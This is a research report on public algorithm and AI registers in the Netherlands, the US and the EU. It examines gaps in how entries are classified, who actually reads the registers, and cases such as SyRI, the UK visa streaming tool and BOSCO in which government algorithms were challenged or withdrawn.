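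A register's total can hide gaps in the important categories. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025), the justice ministry, told parliament in July 2025 that it, the asylum ministry and their agencies had published 32 systems. They had also identified 32 systems that they were obliged to publish under agreements between departments. Only 14 systems were in both groups, though a reader who just counted entries would have thought the work was finished. The other 18 published systems were in category C, which did not have to be published, while 11 impactful algorithms and seven high-risk AI systems had yet to be published. To its credit, the ministry explained all this in its letter and planned to publish the rest by the end of 2025.

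In the American inventory, classification also determines which questions an agency has to answer. The 2024 rules had separate categories for uses that affect rights and uses that affect safety. A use belonged in one or both if its output was a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to critical services. The 2025 rules, issued by a new administration, merged the two into a single "high-impact" category defined by the same kinds of effect. Agencies had to answer the questions on testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for high-impact uses already in operation. If an agency moves a system out of that category, it no longer has to tell the public whether people can appeal.

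The inventories have no permanent identification numbers, so Das and colleagues had to work out which entries described the same system. They matched identical names and numbers by computer, scored the remaining pairs by how similar their titles, descriptions and offices were, and checked the likely matches by hand. They found 1,332 matches between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, but will have missed some systems that agencies renamed, merged or split.

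Of the matched uses, 272 were classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, agencies classified 228 of them as high-impact and 44, or about one in six, as not high-impact. They labelled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They labelled the other 28 simply "not high-impact", which doesn't require one, and gave no reason for 18 of these.

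The written reasons were often generic. Across the whole 2025 inventory, 109 of the 110 entries labeled "presumed" gave a justification, but agencies used only 69 different texts. The Justice Department put the same sentence, a paraphrase of the official definition, in all 32 of its entries with that label. One was for LexisNexis Accurint, whose output the department described identically in 2024 and 2025. The department left the impact assessment question blank in 2024, and after the reclassification it no longer had to answer.

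Some of these changes may be correct. Customs and Border Protection justified one by pointing out that its facial matching at airline check-in is optional for travellers. But the phrase "principal basis" fits systems that decide cases better than systems that choose whom to examine. A welfare algorithm like Amsterdam's selects applications for investigation and leaves the decision to a caseworker, so an agency could argue that its output is never the principal basis for anything, even though applicants would still face the investigation. Agencies classed almost half of the American tools that sort cases this way as high-impact, and they sometimes classified similar tools differently. For example, PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appeared twice in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

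Agencies also left many questions unanswered for the systems that stayed in the top category. They left the question on potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9 per cent) of the high-impact uses in operation. They reported having established sufficient and regular training for the system's operators for only 18.1 per cent. The Justice Department described training as in progress in all its entries. Some of the answers agencies did give contained almost no information. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that it would identify the potential impacts during the impact assessment.

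The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for much of the missing information behind these percentages. It left 94 of the 102 blanks on impacts and did not answer the training question for any of its uses. After a deadline in April 2026, it completed its answers on risk management for most uses and moved the rest to categories that did not require them. The percentages therefore describe gaps in the consolidated file that the public can download, and they do not show that four in five high-impact systems have untrained operators. Some of the missing answers now exist elsewhere.

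### Uses that stay off the public list

Authorities tend to want the most secrecy for systems that look for people who break rules. In November 2025 the Dutch government accepted in a letter to the lower house of parliament that authorities may have to leave out some risk-selection algorithms entirely, or publish them without the indicators a fraudster could manipulate, but must be able to justify the exception. For cases where publication would harm criminal investigations, the Ministry of Justice and Security described a similar approach, in which organisations share what they safely can and keep an internal record of the rest.

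An internal record is better than none, since a later inquiry could request it. But the operator writes it, stores it and decides what belongs in it, and the ministry did not mention any outside check. Fear of evasion can justify leaving out the indicators, but Bagchi found that officials sometimes used it as an excuse and did not explain how openness would make the algorithm less effective. There are probably few cases where merely knowing that a city profiles welfare applicants would help someone cheat.

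Departments of the Dutch central government have until the end of 2026 to register their risk-selection tools. They also agreed to mention automated selection in their privacy statements by then, according to the July 2026 letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat. Parliament had also asked that authorities tell people whenever automated selection had contributed to a decision about them, and explain how to object. The government is waiting for research on administrative law before deciding on that request. Until then, a person selected by an algorithm would have to suspect it and look for the right register entry.

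A system can also stay off the list because its use is so common. In 2024 each entry in the American inventory included a question about common commercial AI tasks, such as summarising long reports. A year later the government moved such products to a separate file, where each agency indicates whether it uses AI for a given task. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot there. The form had no questions about what data agencies put into Copilot or who checks its output. Most of this use is presumably harmless office work, but an official could use the same assistant to summarise an asylum file.

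The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will make registration a legal duty, but it will let companies classify their own systems and keep policing entries secret. The European Commission runs the database under Article 71 of the AI Act, and Article 49 sets out who must register. Companies must enter most kinds of high-risk system before putting them on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private companies that only use them don't have to. A city that uses AI to assess welfare claims would therefore have to appear in the database under its own name, whether or not its national government requires listing.

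Information about systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control goes into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This is better than an internal record because someone outside the operator can look at it. But journalists, campaigners and the people affected have no access, so the public has to trust that the Commission and those authorities will use theirs.

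The Act also lets a company conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a listed field, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As adopted in 2024, the Act still required the company to register such a system, which would give outsiders a chance to dispute the conclusion. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping that requirement as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, while the Council of member states wanted to keep it. Without the requirement, a company could exempt itself without listing the system in the database.

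None of this will help residents soon. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in February 2026 that delays in appointing and funding supervisors had contributed to the Commission's proposal to postpone parts of the Act. The final Omnibus, in force since late July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The database will also be narrower than the Dutch register. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the national address checks, which use hand-written thresholds, would probably not qualify.

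### How entries change from one year to the next

A system and its description in a register can change independently, so readers need to be able to tell which has changed. The Dutch register helps a little by keeping retired systems on the list. In Bagchi's table, 27 of the 193 entries were for algorithms no longer in use. The information can still be confusing. Amsterdam had stopped using ProKid+, an algorithm that predicted which young people might commit crimes, but the entry for the wider programme remained in the register and did not make clear what kind of algorithm was involved.

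The American government publishes a new inventory every year, with a new set of questions. There were 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. After 2024 it dropped questions including whether the AI could act without direct human involvement and whether documentation was available for review. Agencies had answered no to the first for more than 60 per cent of entries, and had reported complete documentation for only 17.2 per cent. Das and colleagues therefore compared answers only where an agency had to answer in both years, so that they would not mistake a deleted question for a refusal to answer.

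The record had improved in some respects. Of 548 matched uses that required a data description in both years, 140 gained one and 46 lost one. These changes had more to do with the departments reporting the systems than with the systems themselves. The Justice Department, which had left many questions blank in 2024, accounted for 105 of the gains, and Veterans Affairs for 34 of the losses.

One of those losses was in the entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, a system at Veterans Affairs. In 2024 the department listed the system's data in detail, including patients' medical conditions, medications, laboratory results and social history. It also disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status, and stated that no personally identifiable information was involved. All three answers were blank in 2025, though nothing in the inventory suggests that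 the department had changed the system. Someone reading only the 2025 file would not have known to ask whether race should affect the score.

An agency can also replace an answer with a different one. The Department of Homeland Security used its Hurricane Score to manage individual cases, and conceded that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In 2024 it named false positives and bias as risks and reported an established process for contesting the outcome. A year later it named only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the demographic data, and said the law precluded an appeal. It explained none of these changes. The model may have stopped using country of origin, which would matter a great deal to the people it scored, or an official may have filled in the form differently. The department retired the system in its July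 2026 update, and the inventory does not establish why.

When an answer disappears, the government may have removed the question, or the agency may have reclassified the system, left the field empty or changed its practice. The latest file looks the same in each case. Das and colleagues could tell some of these cases apart because they had the old files and put considerable effort into matching entries. But as with the Canadian register, the descriptions seldom show whether the practice changed too.

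Most of the recommended changes would cost little. Each system would get a permanent number, old answers would stay visible, and the government would publish a log of changes to the questions. An agency that moved a system into or out of a risk category would give its reasons and state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Agencies would probably resist this last requirement the most, because the reclassifications with no explanation are also the ones that save them the most work.

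Other registers have the same weakness. The two German platforms that Peljto and colleagues audited neither keep earlier versions of their entries nor require updates. Canada is due to publish its second federal register by the end of 2026 to replace the first draft. Unless the government keeps the original entries available and links them to the new ones, readers will have to match the entries themselves to find out which systems have disappeared.

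## Who reads registers and what they do with them

An operator that publishes a complete and accurate entry may never have to answer questions about it if nobody who could ask them reads it. The Dutch government wants its national Algorithm Register to let citizens, organisations and the media monitor the government critically and check that it obeys the law. These groups differ in how likely they are to come across an entry and in what they could do about it. Most of the research on them is Dutch, and much of it dates from 2023, when the national register was a few months old.

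### What residents know

In May 2023 Amsterdam's research department sent an online survey to 200 people picked at random from its existing panel of residents, and 99 completed it over two weeks. The city's register was by then more than two and a half years old, but 94 per cent of respondents had never heard of it, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*. After a short explanation, 39 per cent said they would use it and 45 per cent were unsure.

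With 99 respondents, the margin of error on the 39 per cent would be about ten percentage points even in a random sample. This sample wasn't random, and people who join a survey panel and finish 15 questions about algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours, so awareness across the city may have been even lower. People also tend to visit fewer websites than they say they will.

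Of the respondents, 57 per cent cared whether the city used an algorithm to make a decision, and 90 per cent wanted to be able to contest such a decision. But only 52 per cent had known that the city used algorithms. One respondent pointed out that the register would be useful only to someone who already knew that an algorithm was involved.

The same month, staff from a partner organisation, Digital Rights House, approached people in a park and a community centre and spoke to seven residents in four conversations. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Outreach interviews on the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* reports that few said they would use the register. One approved of it but felt too old to keep up with new technology. Two others liked the idea and said they would use it, but wondered whether the government or an outsider filled it in, and so whether it was accurate. Seven people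 are too few for percentages, but the interviewers reached older residents and mothers minding their children, whom an online panel could easily miss.

Visitor numbers for the national register are old and rough. In the 2022–23 parliamentary year, the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that just over 10,000 people had visited since the launch in December 2022, or about 400 a week. The count left out the separate registers of Amsterdam and the benefits agency UWV, and it didn't distinguish worried applicants from civil servants checking how colleagues had filled in the form. The register now has more than ten times the entries it had at launch, so traffic may have grown too.

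### What happened when people tried the national register

In May and June 2023, ICTU, an organisation that carries out IT projects for Dutch public bodies, tested the national register for the interior ministry. A researcher from the register's own project team held 43 video conversations with 50 people and watched them click through the site. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) does not explain how the team recruited the participants. Only four of the conversations were with people taking part as citizens. Eight were with regulators, eight with academic or technical specialists, six with campaign groups and two with journalists, so the results mostly reflect what professionals think.

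The summary at the front of the report is more favourable than the counts at the back. According to the summary, most respondents found the register clear, easy and reliable. The counts show that 27 of the 50 people were pleased with it, but 31 thought that its aims and audiences were still unclear and that it achieved none of its possible aims. Twenty-eight people found the entries hard to read, and the same number thought the register was not yet very useful to them as citizens.

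Participants had trouble with basic search and navigation. A search for "parkeren", the Dutch verb for parking, returned nothing, while "parkeer" worked. They could not search for a subject and a city together, and many could not find the page that lists all the algorithms until the researcher helped them. The empty fields also worried 18 participants. Some knew that an authority had carried out a data protection assessment but could not find it in the entry, which made them doubt the rest.

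The ministry used the results to rework the homepage, which it had already planned to do, and to expand the answers to common questions. The Algorithm Register's *Release notes* for spring 2024 record further changes to the explanatory text and an automatic translation into Frisian. All these changes were to the website, and there appears to be no documented case in which a visitor's comment led an authority to correct an entry, let alone alter the algorithm. Such a case could easily exist but be unpublished, since Amsterdam has had a comment form under its entries. It would be much easier to find out if an authority published the questions it received and its replies.

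### Why the kind of reader matters

Low traffic would matter less if the few visitors formed the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman consider essential to accountability. As Peljto and colleagues describe it, this audience has to be able to interpret the information and act on it. The same person or group therefore has to find the entry, understand enough to notice that something is wrong, care enough to pursue it, and have some way of making the operator respond. A resident who reads Amsterdam's entry on address checks, feels uneasy and closes the page has met at most the first two requirements.

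Rewriting a technical description in plain Dutch will do little for accountability if the new readers have no means of following it up. Even a dry entry can be enough for a reader with those means. A councillor, for example, could make good use of the interior ministry's account of its address profile, even though it is hard to read.

Critical readers can also come to a register late. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, drew attention after the damage was done. An inquiry could still use an entry that nobody had opened for three years to learn what the authority knew about its system and when. This depends on the authority keeping old versions, and it comes too late for the people already harmed.

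### Regulators and watchdogs

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, studied the readers most likely to form a critical audience. She analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public organisations that make registers and others from the oversight bodies and watchdogs that are supposed to use them. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) appears to describe an earlier stage of the study. It reports that by October 2023 she had analysed five registers and held 20 interviews, with six responsible managers, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdogs.

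The oversight bodies and watchdogs did not find the registers useful. Peljto and colleagues report that public organisations chose what to disclose, and that only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Many entries describe chatbots and parking tools, for which nobody would expect such an assessment, so the share among systems that affect people's rights would be more informative than the 5 per cent figure.

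The interviewees also wanted different things. One found it useful just to know that an algorithm was running, to keep track of risks. Another wanted to know how an authority maintains a system, what checks it has built in, and when it plans to stop using it. A single form is unlikely to satisfy both. One interviewee recalled that the original aim had been to let citizens check for unlawful discrimination. That aim had since become so diluted that it was impossible to say which information would serve it, or whether the register was working.

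Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers are not currently a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations that fill them in. She thinks registering algorithms may lead officials to use them more responsibly. If so, a register could improve a system even if nobody outside the organisation reads it.

### How filling in a form could change a system

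van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers*, studied this internal effect at six Dutch public organisations and combined what they found into a model process for running a register. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet had earlier presented the process in six steps. For a city with a welfare algorithm, they might work like this:

1. Staff make an inventory and discover a scoring tool that the legal department had never heard of.
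2. They classify its risk, so somebody has to think about what a wrong score does to an applicant.
3. They collect documents for an internal record and find that nobody ever did an impact assessment.
4. Colleagues review the text before publication, and a lawyer objects to a variable that the data team had considered harmless.
5. The city publishes the entry, and managers know that a journalist could ring up about it.
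6. Staff have to keep the entry current until the algorithm's retirement, which gives them a reason to look at it again.

Applicants benefit only if somebody acts on what was found, for instance by doing the missing assessment, dropping the variable or withdrawing the tool. The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the earlier ones. Kari Spijker of the ACM, where registration had led to a longer internal list, told NL Digital Government that the register had also helped the regulator work more responsibly. An Amsterdam official, also interviewed by NL Digital Government, called registration a starting point and said the real work was discussing safeguards and risks. Neither gives an example of an algorithm that changed.

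Interviews with the organisations are weak evidence for the effect. The people who run a register have put months into it and represent their employer, so they have reason to find it worthwhile. They can remember a useful meeting without knowing whether it changed anything. They would also find it hard to separate the register's influence from the other pressures on Dutch authorities to check their algorithms at the time, including the childcare scandal, data protection law and the coming AI Act. The organisations that had a register to discuss may also have been more conscientious to begin with.

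A related paper, *Realizing the Accountability of Algorithms in the Public Sector* (2024), models the process that each of six organisations "applies or envisions", so some of the steps may still be plans. In the 2023 presentation, one interviewee supported the disciplining effect by comparing registers to other forms of openness that let people see whether civil servants do their job properly. That is an expectation about officials' behaviour, not an observation of it. Nieuwenhuizen calls the effect "potential", but Peljto and colleagues omit that qualification when they write that she documents it.

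Officials also seem able to fill in the form without much reflection. Tilburg joined the register without having done impact assessments for its profiling algorithms. According to Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, some organisations regarded the register as a governance mechanism, but others saw it as just an endpoint. One interviewee warned that the register becomes a token gesture without time and money to maintain it.

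Dated records would be better evidence than further interviews of whether registration has the effect officials describe. If it does, some impact assessments should begin shortly after staff notice they are missing, and some tools listed in internal records should be absent from the published register. Researchers could compare these dates with those from similar authorities that had not yet joined. The effect may also fade, because officials who worry about journalists when they publish an entry, and then hear nothing for two years, will probably take the next one less seriously.

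### An early argument about the first registers

Since registers began, some people have hoped that officials would behave better if they might be watched. Less than a month after Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them in an editorial letter. He thought they could help people to see AI as an ordinary public utility, and could create a culture in which users watch AI services and so determine how those services behave. He wrote that the possibility that "someone may be watching" was enough to make a positive difference.

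Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that he was admiring what the registers were meant to be. At the time, Helsinki had five entries and Amsterdam three, mostly for what they call uncontentious bureaucratic uses. Welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm, were missing, and Cath and Jansen thought the most sensitive systems were unlikely ever to appear, for political reasons. The registers covered only systems the cities ran themselves. Amsterdam's left out private companies' scanning cars and the police's facial recognition trials, though it described the city's own scanning cars and a crowd-monitoring experiment at the same locations as the police trials.

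Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater", comparing it to security theatre, the visible measures at an airport that make travellers feel safe without making them much safer. They also object that a city registers a system only after deciding to use it, so the register does not address whether the city should use it at all. During 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries from the register's homepage, including one for the crowd-monitoring experiment, and Cath and Jansen could not establish why.

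The critics were slightly unfair about the registers' content. One of Amsterdam's three entries was for an algorithm that estimated how likely residents were to be letting their homes illegally to tourists, which most of those residents would probably call contentious. But the critics also acknowledged that it was too early to assess the registers' positive effects and that the city's staff were open about the limits, and they said they hoped the experiment would succeed.

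Later evidence partly contradicts their prediction. Dutch registers now include tools for deciding welfare claims, comparing faces and selecting addresses for home visits, and the American inventory includes systems that score prisoners. But authorities still choose what to list. In October 2024, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that an audit office had found only 5 per cent of central government's AI systems in the register. The office had counted 167 experiments as well as 120 systems in regular use, so the figure does not show that 95 per cent of working systems were missing. Its spokesman also saw "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". Nieuwenhuizen's interviews also support the charge of selective disclosure, and reporters revealed Breda's unlawful profiling.

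None of this evidence supports Floridi's hope that users would determine how AI services behave. The interviews make plausible his more modest hope that officials behave better when people might be watching, but it remains unproven for the reasons above.

A register that 94 per cent of surveyed residents had never heard of cannot have given many of them a false sense of security, which weakens the charge that registers are theatre. If it reassures anyone, it is more likely to be councillors, ministers and academics, who know it exists and may assume that somebody is therefore dealing with the matter. That would arguably be worse, because they are the people who could otherwise have asked whether anyone was.

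### What different readers could see in one entry

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how far one entry would take a capable reader. They worked with a Dutch city that they do not name and chose a high-risk system from its register. The system, Avola, turns the written rules on welfare eligibility into software that advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. The entry covers the datasets, the legal articles, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure, and it records that the city carried out data protection and fundamental rights assessments. By the standards of most registers it is a good one.

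The researchers chose eight participants for their expertise: four municipal staff, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from campaign groups. Six of them attended a three-hour mapping workshop, with city staff in one session and the outsiders in another. Each received a large printed diagram of the system, based mainly on the register entry, and a worksheet of 11 questions. They spent 40 minutes adding to the diagram alone and another 40 comparing notes.

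The campaigners focused on technical and procedural gaps. They could not tell what kind of algorithm Avola was, who had taken part in the assessments, when the assessments took place, or whether they applied to the current version of the software. They named complaint routes missing from the entry, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also thought few citizens would manage a freedom-of-information request, which the entry offers as a way to learn more.

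City staff explained that the aldermen commission the system, rely on the risk assessments to approve or reject it before use, and then answer to the city council. An outsider who wanted the system changed would need to know this more than almost anything else, and only insiders could explain it.

The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power" and that their office cares more about how a decision affects a citizen than how the system works. They asked whether citizens could tell which data about them the city used, and which department would handle a request for information.

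The researchers then used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how the safeguards in the entry could fail one after another. Suppose Avola receives out-of-date information about an applicant. The caseworker trusts the software because it "only" applies the law, and refuses the benefit. The applicant complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker. If nobody compares complaints, nobody notices that the same error keeps occurring or tells the supplier to fix it. The applicant turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the city checked that the software follows the law. The documents mention "legal tests" without explaining them, so a court case would lack evidence.

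The sequence is hypothetical, and the study found no applicant to whom it had happened. But some of its steps are based on the city's fundamental rights assessment. The public can see in the register only that this assessment exists, but the city let the researchers read it. They found no sign of rights violations in it. Where the form asks how the city measures errors, the city answered that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify, which it cannot know without counting them.

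Eight people and one system are a small basis for general claims. The researchers consulted no welfare applicants or developers, and one of the two campaigners worked for Open State Foundation, which has long criticised the Dutch register. Even so, the participants were unusually well prepared and had three hours and expert help. The outsiders among them still left with more questions than answers, so an ordinary visitor to the website would not get further.

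### Making registers useful to intermediaries

According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen advises authorities who want outside accountability to write for transparency intermediaries. These intermediaries have different powers. A Dutch municipal ombudsman reports to the city council and can investigate, and the municipality has to cooperate. A short entry naming someone who can answer questions may be enough for the ombudsman, who can demand the rest. A campaign group has no right to that cooperation, so it needs the documents themselves, with dates and software versions. Otherwise it has to spend months on information requests, as Bits of Freedom did.

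The mapping study suggests which documents matter most. With a link to the full impact assessment, the campaigners could have found answers to several of their questions at once, including who took part. Error rates, the number of complaints, what the city did about them and the name of the politician who approved the system would have helped both the campaigners and the ombudsman. The city could publish all of this without revealing a selection threshold or a claimant's data.

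Journalists and researchers, who look for patterns across many authorities, need good data more than well-written descriptions. In ICTU's test, the download button delivered the whole register even when a visitor had searched for one city, and the blank fields made the file less useful. Participants also wanted to see how descriptions had changed. Twenty of the 50 questioned whether the algorithm was the right thing to describe and suggested covering the whole chain of decisions around it. Avola's entry would then have included the caseworker and the complaints desk from the start.

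Peljto and colleagues report that the organisation IA Ciudadana surveyed 34 registers in the EU and recommended giving campaign groups a say in which categories of system authorities must list. IA Ciudadana also wants registers to cover systems still in development, which would partly address Cath and Jansen's objection about timing. Campaigners have a better chance of stopping a welfare algorithm if they read about it before the city signs the contract than if they find it already in use.

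Intermediaries also need people to bring them cases. Eight of ICTU's participants wanted decision letters to name the algorithm involved and refer to its register entry. This would reach the residents who matter most when they have a reason to care, and would give an ombudsman or a lawyer something specific to work from. It seems the most promising change, though it would take more work than a better search box, since every department would have to know which of its decisions involved an algorithm.

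Cath and Jansen note that scrutiny of this kind usually depends on a small number of underfunded and overworked experts, campaigners and investigative journalists. Better entries would save them time, but somebody would still have to pay for the hours they spend reading. The city in the mapping study was also short of staff, and an official there blamed the thin answers in its assessment on a lack of expertise or resources. Publishing an existing assessment takes less work than writing a new explanation for the public. An authority has good reason to hesitate, because publication would expose answers like the one about marginal errors, but the case for outsiders requesting the assessment is stronger.

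## How government algorithms have been stopped or changed

Governments were withdrawing algorithms before the first AI registers existed, and those cases give some idea of what it takes to stop one. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked researchers and campaigners in each country for examples, then searched news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. Of the 61 cases, 32 involved policing and law, and 12 involved welfare and benefit fraud. Authorities had already put 31 of the systems into use. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition that the authority may never have tried.

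The researchers also recorded what had influenced each decision:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
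| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 reasons per system, so they don't show which reason was decisive. The most common reason was doubt that the system worked. Officials' doubts often came with outside pressure, so they may not have been correcting their mistakes on their own. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical press coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge.

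Of the 19 cases classed as "legal action", nine were bans on facial recognition or predictive policing that city councils passed after years of campaigning. About ten were lawsuits and formal complaints.

Registers are not among the reasons, but the fieldwork ran from February to September 2020, and Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers only that September. The count therefore can't be used to judge whether registers help. Redden and colleagues had so much trouble tracing systems that they recommended public registers at every level of government.

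Bad publicity was often not enough to stop a government algorithm. Automated systems in Michigan and Australia wrongly accused thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits and left them to prove otherwise. Both ran for years despite critical reviews and press coverage, until legal challenges succeeded. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent evaluation of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, which helped it decide not to adopt the system.

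### SyRI: a lawsuit against a published law

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, the tax authority or other public bodies formed a partnership and asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI. The ministry then linked their data, which could cover people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. If the analysis pointed to a raised risk, the minister sent the partners a "risk report" marking a person as worth investigating. The authorities did not separately inform that person, though anyone could ask whether a report about them existed.

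Legislation had set out SyRI's purpose, its users and the permitted types of data since 2014, so outsiders could learn of the system without a leak and opponents had something to challenge. In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups, a national council representing benefit claimants, and two writers sued the state. The trade union federation FNV later joined them. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief warning of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2020).

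On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI law did not strike the fair balance that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires between fighting fraud and respecting private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). It found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, which removed the legal basis for every SyRI project. There had been five since 2015, two of them in Rotterdam neighbourhoods.

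An earlier intervention had been much weaker. In 2005 officials began comparing water consumption with the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised how investigators linked the records, they built a separate environment for this work, called the "black box". The criticism changed the method but did not stop the record linking, which later became SyRI.

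The national Algorithm Register opened almost three years after the SyRI judgment. An entry for SyRI would probably have repeated much of what the legislation said, which the claimants could already read. The court objected to how little anyone could check. An entry that included the risk model and its indicators might have partly met that objection, but fraud investigators are especially reluctant to publish such details.

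### The UK visa tool: withdrawn before a hearing

For years the UK Home Office sorted every visa application with what it called a streaming tool, according to campaigners quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020). The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that applicants from a secret list of nationalities were more likely to get a red rating, which led to extra scrutiny and a lower chance of getting a visa.

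The charity and the legal campaign group Foxglove applied for judicial review in June 2020, asking a court to declare the tool unlawful and halt its use. They argued first that using nationality in this way was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) explains that they also called the tool irrational because a "suspect" nationality led to more refusals, which then justified keeping that nationality on the list. The barristers added that officials were encouraged to rely on the rating, which made them more likely to see what it had led them to expect.

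The government agreed to suspend the tool before a judge could hear the case. In a letter of 3 August, its lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The suspension took effect four days later. The campaigners got what they wanted in about two months, much sooner than they would have through a full trial.

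The case was settled before any court decided whether the tool was unlawful, and the Home Office rejected the claim of discrimination, HuffPost UK reported. The department admitted to Computer Weekly that it had a list of higher-risk countries but would not name them. It promised a new process by the autumn, but applicants still had to trust it to make that process fairer.

A register might have made more difference here than with SyRI, but the UK's transparency standard did not exist until November 2021. An honest entry under such a standard would have listed nationality among the data. The discrimination claim rested on that fact, so lawyers could have raised it years earlier. They would have needed more detail to find the feedback loop, including how officials compiled the list of countries and how often they revised it. The Home Office could also have left the countries out of the entry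 to prevent applicants from gaming the system, a reason that UK guidance accepts.

### BOSCO: finding the errors and winning the code

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on electricity. When someone applies, the energy company enters their details into BOSCO, a government program that checks whether they qualify and returns a green or red flag. The company has to follow the result. A refusal comes with no explanation, so the applicant cannot tell whether the mistake was in the form, the data or the program.

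Civio, a Spanish organisation that combines journalism with legal action, had been explaining the discount to the public. Its *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts that dozens of people called after BOSCO wrongly turned them down. Civio requested the source code and the documents describing the program. Civio found from the documents that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and worked with the authorities to correct the problems. Only 1.1 million of about 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount at the time, which Civio blamed partly on the software and partly on the complicated application process.

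Civio found these errors without seeing any code. Spain's transparency council had decided in February 2019 that Civio should get the technical specification and test results, but not the source code. Civio went to court for the code to check for further errors, and lost in 2021 and again in 2024.

The government argued that copyright protected BOSCO's code and that attackers could study it for unknown weaknesses. A senior official responsible for the ministry's IT gave evidence that staff might not notice an attack that exploited one. BOSCO was connected to tax and social security databases, and its own records could show that an applicant was disabled or a victim of gender-based violence.

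Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, rejected these arguments on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). It accepted that copyright covered BOSCO, but held that an exception to the right of access must be justified and proportionate. The judges found that the government had not described the security risks specifically enough. They added that designers can anticipate such risks and that open code can also make software safer. They weighed the risks against the purpose of the discount, which protects people from energy poverty, and the fact that an automated system repeats an error in case after case.

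The judges also held that an explanation of how BOSCO worked was insufficient, because only the program itself would show whether its instructions followed the law. They ordered the government to hand over the code. The order goes further than most register standards, which call for an explanation and make a link to the code optional at best. The ruling does not entitle everyone to the code of every public algorithm, because courts will still have to weigh the risks in each case. In this one, the judges gave heavy weight to the stakes for applicants.

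Civio won its case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report 2025*. The ruling had given other campaigners a precedent, but nobody outside the government had yet used the code to find a remaining error.

Civio has campaigned for a compulsory national register of public algorithms. A typical entry for BOSCO would have described the rules the program was supposed to apply, which were already public in legislation. The errors occurred where the program departed from those rules. The entry would have exposed them only if it had linked to the specification and test results, or included the number of rejected applicants who turned out to be eligible.

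### Inquiries that began with a register

Register entries have also prompted inquiries. The clearest example is probably de Troya and colleagues' study of Avola, a Dutch welfare system, which began with a city's register entry. A councillor or lawyer could have started from the same entry and asked to see the fundamental rights assessment. But the researchers depended on the city's cooperation, and their study does not report that Avola changed.

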